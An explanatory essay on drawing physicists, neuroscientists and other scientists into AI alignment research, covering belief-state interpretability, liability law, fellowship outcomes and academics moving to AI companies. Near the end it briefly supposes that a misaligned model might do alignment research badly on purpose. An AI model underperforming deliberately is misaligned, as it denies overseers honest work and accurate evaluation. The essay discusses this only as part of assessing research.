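Suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. At each step it prints a 0 or a 1. In state A it prints 0 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. After printing, it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer knows these rules but sees only the printed symbols. If p is the observer's probability that the machine is in A, then after a 0 the new probability is:

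p′ = [0.8p × 0.9 + 0.2(1 − p) × 0.1] / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

The denominator is the total probability of seeing a 0. The numerator is the probability of seeing a 0 and ending up in A, either because the machine was in A and stayed there or because it switched from B. For a 1, the 0.8 and 0.2 swap.

If the probability of A starts at 0.5, a 0 raises it to 0.74, and a second 0 raises it to 0.84. If the second symbol is a 1 instead, the probability falls to 0.43. This is below 0.5 because the machine may have switched states since the first symbol, so the later symbol is better evidence of the current state.

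For any number of states, Shai and colleagues write the same rule as:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row listing the probability of each state, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another and printing symbol x. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The list η is the observer's belief state. With two hidden states it is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The rule determines every point the observer can reach, so the researchers could draw the pattern of these points in advance and then look for it inside a network.

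They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings from a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. The network received only the strings and learned to predict the next symbol. This machine's reachable belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers then examined the residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer of this transformer reads and adds to. Using linear regression, they found a plane in which the network's activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the picture collapsed to a point in the middle, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the regression.

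This experiment could not show whether the network represented beliefs or only its prediction of the next symbol. The two-state machine has the same problem. The chance that its next symbol is 0 equals 0.2 + 0.6p, so anything that records the prediction also records p. The researchers therefore trained a second network on the output of a machine that prints two random bits and then a third bit showing whether the first two differ. An observer of this machine can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits.

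The second network kept these states apart. Distances between belief states closely matched distances between the network's representations, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. No single layer held the whole pattern, so the researchers could recover the belief states only by combining all the layers.

The objection that AI systems differ too much from the systems other sciences study is weak here, because the mathematics concerns any good predictor. It applies to a transformer without assuming that transformers resemble brains. For the same reason, the result is little evidence about whether knowledge of ant colonies or institutions will transfer equally well.

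The 2024 machines had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states. They also noted that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests a way around this problem. According to Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Shai and others found that when several hidden machines generate the data together, a transformer keeps a separate belief state for each one. For ten independent two-state machines, this takes ten numbers instead of the 1,023 needed for a single combined belief state.

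Jerpelea, at Columbia University, also tested the idea on more realistic text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching direction according to a hidden rule. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the prose. A linear readout of the transformer's activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The fit to the ideal belief state was much looser than in the toy experiments, with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the directions followed a different rule, reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the directions rather than from learning how one followed another.

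Shai and Riechers have since studied existing language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, tested six open-source models on strings of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden-state machines. The models had not been trained on these strings, so they had to infer each pattern from the string itself. The researchers could still decode the belief states, and the best R² for each combination of model and machine was between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the belief state in a model's activations with a different one, its prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have that effect.

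This is better, though not conclusive, evidence that the models use the representation. A belief state includes the information needed for the next prediction, and that part alone might explain the effect. Balcells and colleagues have not settled whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions. They also chose machines that produce fairly predictable strings and have distinctive belief patterns.

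This is probably the clearest case in PIBBSS-connected work of a method transferring successfully to interpretability. Its benefit to alignment is still unproven, since neither the 2024 experiments nor these later tests looked for deception or other misbehaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute thought it promising enough to support with a grant from its Alignment Project.

### A law professor's proposal

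Fewer projects came from the social sciences, but one from the 2023 fellowship drew attention outside AI safety. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, asked how courts could make AI companies pay for the risks they create. Under ordinary negligence law, a company usually pays only if it was careless. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful.

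Some disasters would still be too large for any company or insurer to cover, and the threat of a later lawsuit means little if nobody could pay. Weil proposes letting courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, and the same failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion. The average cost of that larger risk is $1 billion, so the company would owe roughly that much on top of the $10 million. This would give companies a financial reason to prevent catastrophes they could never pay for afterwards. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure, and experts may disagree about it enormously.

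Weil published the proposal as a paper in 2024, and the news site Vox covered it. He is now also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and says the PIBBSS fellowship gave him his start in AI safety. His work is closer to AI governance than to alignment research, because it gives developers a reason to make their systems safe but leaves the technical problem to them.

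## Wider recruitment and the evidence on results, 2024 to 2026

PIBBSS chose scholars for their knowledge of natural and social systems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a different reason for recruiting outsiders. He argued that the field had too few people with enough technical skill to work on its hardest problems, and that physics was the best place to find them.

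### The dispute over physicists

Wentworth compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thought they were working on problems where they could make progress and neglecting the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

He explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether his results matter, and after some years most people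 in the field are like Bob. Wentworth added that many people notice the hard version of a problem, see no way to begin, and reflexively switch to something easier.

He blamed recruitment through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. In his view, these clubs mostly supplied ordinary science undergraduates, while the hard problems need roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. He meant the skill rather than the credential, as he has only an undergraduate degree himself. But he thought doctorates in other technical fields, including machine learning, usually give people less general technical skill. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of study. He also wanted the physicists to form a mostly separate community to avoid picking up the existing field's habits.

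Wentworth assumed that most alignment research is beside the point, and anyone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to accept his remedy. His evidence about physicists was personal experience, particularly with the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Those people had probably already found a way into the subject, so they are a poor guide to what other physicists would do.

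A recruiter involved with ML4Good, which runs machine-learning bootcamps for people interested in AI safety, replied that the field had already tried selecting for brilliance. The recruiter had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them, and had invited mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris. In the long run, the recruiter said, the people who did well in the field were motivated, knew the arguments about AI risk, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. ML4Good therefore scores applicants on several qualities. The recruiter also thought that Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing theorist who spent time at OpenAI, had mostly applied techniques he already knew and had not helped safety much.

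This experience is useful, but the recruiter gave no figures and admitted that Aaronson was a single case. Olympiad medallists also lack the years of technical study that Wentworth considered essential. The reply is therefore better evidence against selecting people for raw ability than against recruiting postdocs.

A later reviewer of Wentworth's post said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and that much of what he called looking under the streetlight was a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another reviewer found his account insightful but thought researchers could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. Even an organiser of ILIAD was uneasy about the post and defended research on debate and sparse autoencoders. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, recalls learning in his first month in AI safety that a physics doctorate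 alone did not qualify him to do the research.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on problems of the kind Wentworth had in mind. A statistical physicist who spent two weeks there describes them in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. Suppose researchers run a model on a million random inputs and see no dangerous behaviour. They can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but a system that answers a billion questions a day could still fail thousands of times a day. They could never run enough tests to show that the rate was below 10⁻³⁰.

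ARC's researchers want to estimate such rates from the network's internal structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, then the probability of all three is below 10⁻³⁰. The hard part is showing that the conditions are independent. If the first always causes the other two, the probability could be close to 10⁻¹⁰, which is 20 orders of magnitude higher.

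ARC recruits theoretical physicists, usually for a ten-week visit before any permanent job. It gave one visitor small projects that suited a background in statistical physics, and much of the daily work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. The visit supports Wentworth's claim that physicists can find a way to start on hard alignment problems, but the problems were still unsolved when the visitor left, so it is not yet evidence that physicists can solve them.

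### Olah's appeal to neuroscientists

In March 2026 Chris Olah made a similar appeal to neuroscientists in his keynote at Cosyne, the largest conference in computational and systems neuroscience. The conference had 1,366 attendees in Lisbon that year. Olah spoke by video and asked the organisers not to post the talk online. The only detailed public account seems to be *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by a neuroscientist in the audience who relied partly on notes, so the details are less certain than if the talk had been recorded.

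Olah told the audience that they had "two to three years" to influence how AI affects the world. The attendee could not remember whether Olah said what would happen after that. Olah said his worries included alignment failures, new weapons and authoritarian governments using AI to keep power. He then described research on what happens inside language models.

Anthropic's researchers had recently found activation patterns for emotions such as joy and anxiety, and could strengthen or weaken them to change how a model behaved. The patterns correspond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the researchers found no sign that the model has a lasting emotional state of its own.

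He gave two main reasons why neuroscientists should help. Brains and language models both have neurons, so some of the same methods may work on both. Language models are also much easier to study than brains, as he had argued in 2021, so researchers who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand the brain either. The second reason is an argument that neuroscience would benefit, but it does not show that alignment would, unless what neuroscientists learn from the models also helps people control them.

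The attendee accepted both points but thought Olah had misjudged his audience. Ten years earlier, someone fascinated by intelligence in general might well have become a neuroscientist. Since then, most such people had gone into AI, where there is far more money, and those who remained in neuroscience wanted to understand animals and brains. The attendee was still more interested in worms than in superhuman machines. The talk seems to have been poorly received, and the audience applauded an openly hostile question.

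If the attendee is right, neuroscience may have fewer potential recruits than its size suggests. This is only one person's impression, but it fits Kaplan's earlier view that senior physicists were unlikely to change fields.

### What happens to people in the programmes

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in AI safety research that is open to people without previous experience. It pays $3,850 a week in the United States and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, and more than 40% received a full-time job offer. Anthropic lists physics, computer science, mathematics and cybersecurity among the suitable backgrounds, but requires fellows to be fluent in Python.

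An offer rate of 40% after only four months is high for somebody who wants a job. But Anthropic does not break the figure down by original field, so most of the successful fellows could be computer scientists. It also does not say how many accepted their offers, or whether they went on to work on alignment.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports similar estimates from mentors, who thought 77% of the scholars they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, 41% could get an offer from an AI safety team, and 16% could found a new safety organisation. The 41% is close to Anthropic's figure, but it is a forecast by mentors who had spent months helping those scholars.

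A later survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024), reported that about 68% of alumni had published alignment research, and that 78% of those gave MATS at least part of the credit. These figures come closer to measuring benefit to alignment, although a publication may be useless and alumni judged the programme's influence themselves. The survey divides alumni by level of degree (40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% doctorate), but does not show whether the physicists published more than the programmers. PIBBSS recruits almost entirely from other disciplines, but its figures rely mainly on its organisers' judgement.

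All these programmes also choose their participants. Suppose a programme admits 50 of its 1,000 applicants, and 20 of those 50 get job offers. The programme can truthfully advertise a 40% success rate, although only 2% of applicants got a job through it. Some of the 20 would have been hired anyway, because employers want the same qualities that got them admitted.

The problem is worse for individual stories. An astronomer who joins Anthropic's interpretability team may describe the move on Twitter, and journalists and podcasters interview the physicists who founded the company. A biologist who studies machine learning for a year, gets no offers and returns to the laboratory is unlikely to write about it, and nobody counts such people. The published stories might look much the same whether one scientist in three succeeds or one in a hundred.

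A programme could learn more about its effect by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. The two groups should start out similar, so a large difference in their alignment work two years later would probably be due to the programme. Comparing physicists with computer scientists in both groups would also show whether the programme helps outsiders more. Only a few applicants fall near the cutoff each year, but the larger programmes could combine several cohorts to get enough.

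### The cost of changing subject

There is much better data on what happens when scientists in general change subject. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses millions of papers and patents to test whether researchers' work has less impact when they move away from their previous work.

For papers, they measured how far an author had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's earlier papers. They treated each set of citations as a vector and subtracted the cosine of the angle between the two vectors from one. A score of 0 means the author is citing the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means none of the journals overlap. For example, if a physicist used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the cosine is 0.5 and so is the score. The researchers counted a paper as high-impact if it was in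 the top 5% by citations for its field and year.

About 7% of the papers with the smallest moves were high-impact, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. Work that involved a large move was also less likely to be published.

Scientists might change subject because their work is already going badly, which would make the move look more harmful than it is. The researchers therefore also studied unexpected events that pushed people out of a subject or drew them into one, including the COVID-19 pandemic. They still found a substantial penalty, so weak researchers are unlikely to explain all of it. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), from The Unjournal, praises the data but suggests that changes in journals' preferences and the timing of rewards might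 explain some of the penalty. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields and argues that the study pays too little attention to the benefits of moving.

The result suggests that scientists who move into alignment research will probably write less successful first papers than they would have in their home fields. But citations are a poor measure of whether the move was worthwhile. Judged by citations, Kaplan's move from physics would look like a great success because his 2020 paper on scaling laws has been enormously influential, but that paper was capabilities research. Some alignment work appears as blog posts or company reports, which standard databases often miss. And a moderately useful paper in a small field may do more good than a highly cited one in a crowded field.

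The penalty also depends on how far each paper departs from its author's earlier work. A physicist who has worked on interpretability for five years has new references and colleagues, so another paper on the subject is no longer a large move. The study is therefore better evidence about the initial penalty for changing fields than about the value of a second career.

### Professors at the AI companies

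Many of the people now joining AI companies are beyond the fellowship stage of their careers. *The Atlantic* counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (ifanr, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on academics leaving universities for AI companies. The count does not distinguish alignment from capabilities research, and individual cases include both.

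Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said minutes after winning mathematics' most prestigious award that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) also reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* (Wu, 2026) reports that Jelani Nelson, who chaired electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, took leave to join Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so Nelson moved into capabilities research, although Anthropic describes itself as a safety company.

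The essay *What just happened?* argues that the distinction between safety and capabilities work has lost most of its meaning, because alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade and helped the leading companies race ahead in the name of safety. That is a good reason to look at what people do after they move, whatever their team is called, but the distinction is still useful. A mathematician who works out how to bound a model's failure rate and one who makes pretraining cheaper may both affect safety and capabilities, but in very different proportions.

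The best data on such moves comes from *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Adjusted for inflation, annual pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while in universities it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who moved permanently to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. They earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia.

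The people in the study were already AI researchers, and the employment figures end in 2019, so it offers little evidence about how well a biologist would do after retraining. It does suggest that a scientist who joins a company to work on alignment may publish much less of what they learn. About 70% of the researchers who moved to industry were still there five years later, according to ifanr's account of the same study. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to a report from the technology news site The Information cited by Zhang Yaqi (2026) in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

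Chandar and Frazier (2026), an economist and a legal scholar who stayed in academia, object in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society needs people outside the companies who understand AI well enough to govern it. They point out that company staff use models months ahead of the public ones, and that expertise is becoming concentrated in the companies. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, told Tiku, without naming the companies, that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks the companies' influence on research starts before anyone is hired, because researchers who hope for a job at Anthropic may avoid work or recommendations that would hurt their chances.

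Researchers may still have good reasons to join an AI company. Anca Dragan left Berkeley for Google DeepMind because she needed data, computing power and money for safety research on the most advanced models. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation studying AI's effect on workers, expects the economists to press their new employers to release more data. Whether a move helps alignment depends partly on how much the person can publish and on who is left to check the company's claims. A mathematician who strengthens a company's safety team, for example, may no longer be able to advise a regulator independently.

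### Which skills still matter

AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's figure that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. This makes programming, once the main obstacle for scientists, less of a barrier. Ziegler spent six weeks in 2018 learning to rebuild algorithms by hand, but a biologist today can ask an agent to write and run much of that code. Employers still test for programming, and someone who cannot read the code may not notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

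But AI can also do much of what physicists are good at. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of less than $3 per correct answer. At first it seemed to have solved nearly 90%, but it then found subtle errors in some of the physicists' solutions. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check his old papers, and it has comments on nearly every one.

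So skill at long calculations is no longer much of a reason to recruit a physicist. Kagan-Kans suggests that physicists may be able to calculate less and spend more time on concepts, where the open questions are too vague to turn into test questions. Kaplan does this sort of work when he looks for the largest trend in a subject, as he often does, and so does ARC when it tries to say precisely what it would mean to understand a network.

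Raju does not plan a second version of his test, because he thinks AI can now do roughly the hardest well-defined calculations that people can. Open research questions have no agreed answer to check a model's work against, so someone has to judge whether the results matter. A scientist who can tell that a result is trivial, or that a line of work rests on a bad assumption, may still be able to contribute. Alignment research may need this judgment more than most fields, because it is hard to score and a misaligned model might do it badly on purpose.

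But AI is improving quickly. About six months before Kagan-Kans's article, a leading model failed the first problem Raju tried on it, and in September his preliminary results showed the leading models solving only about 60% of the set. Someone who starts a two-year retraining plan now cannot assume AI will have the same weaknesses when they finish.
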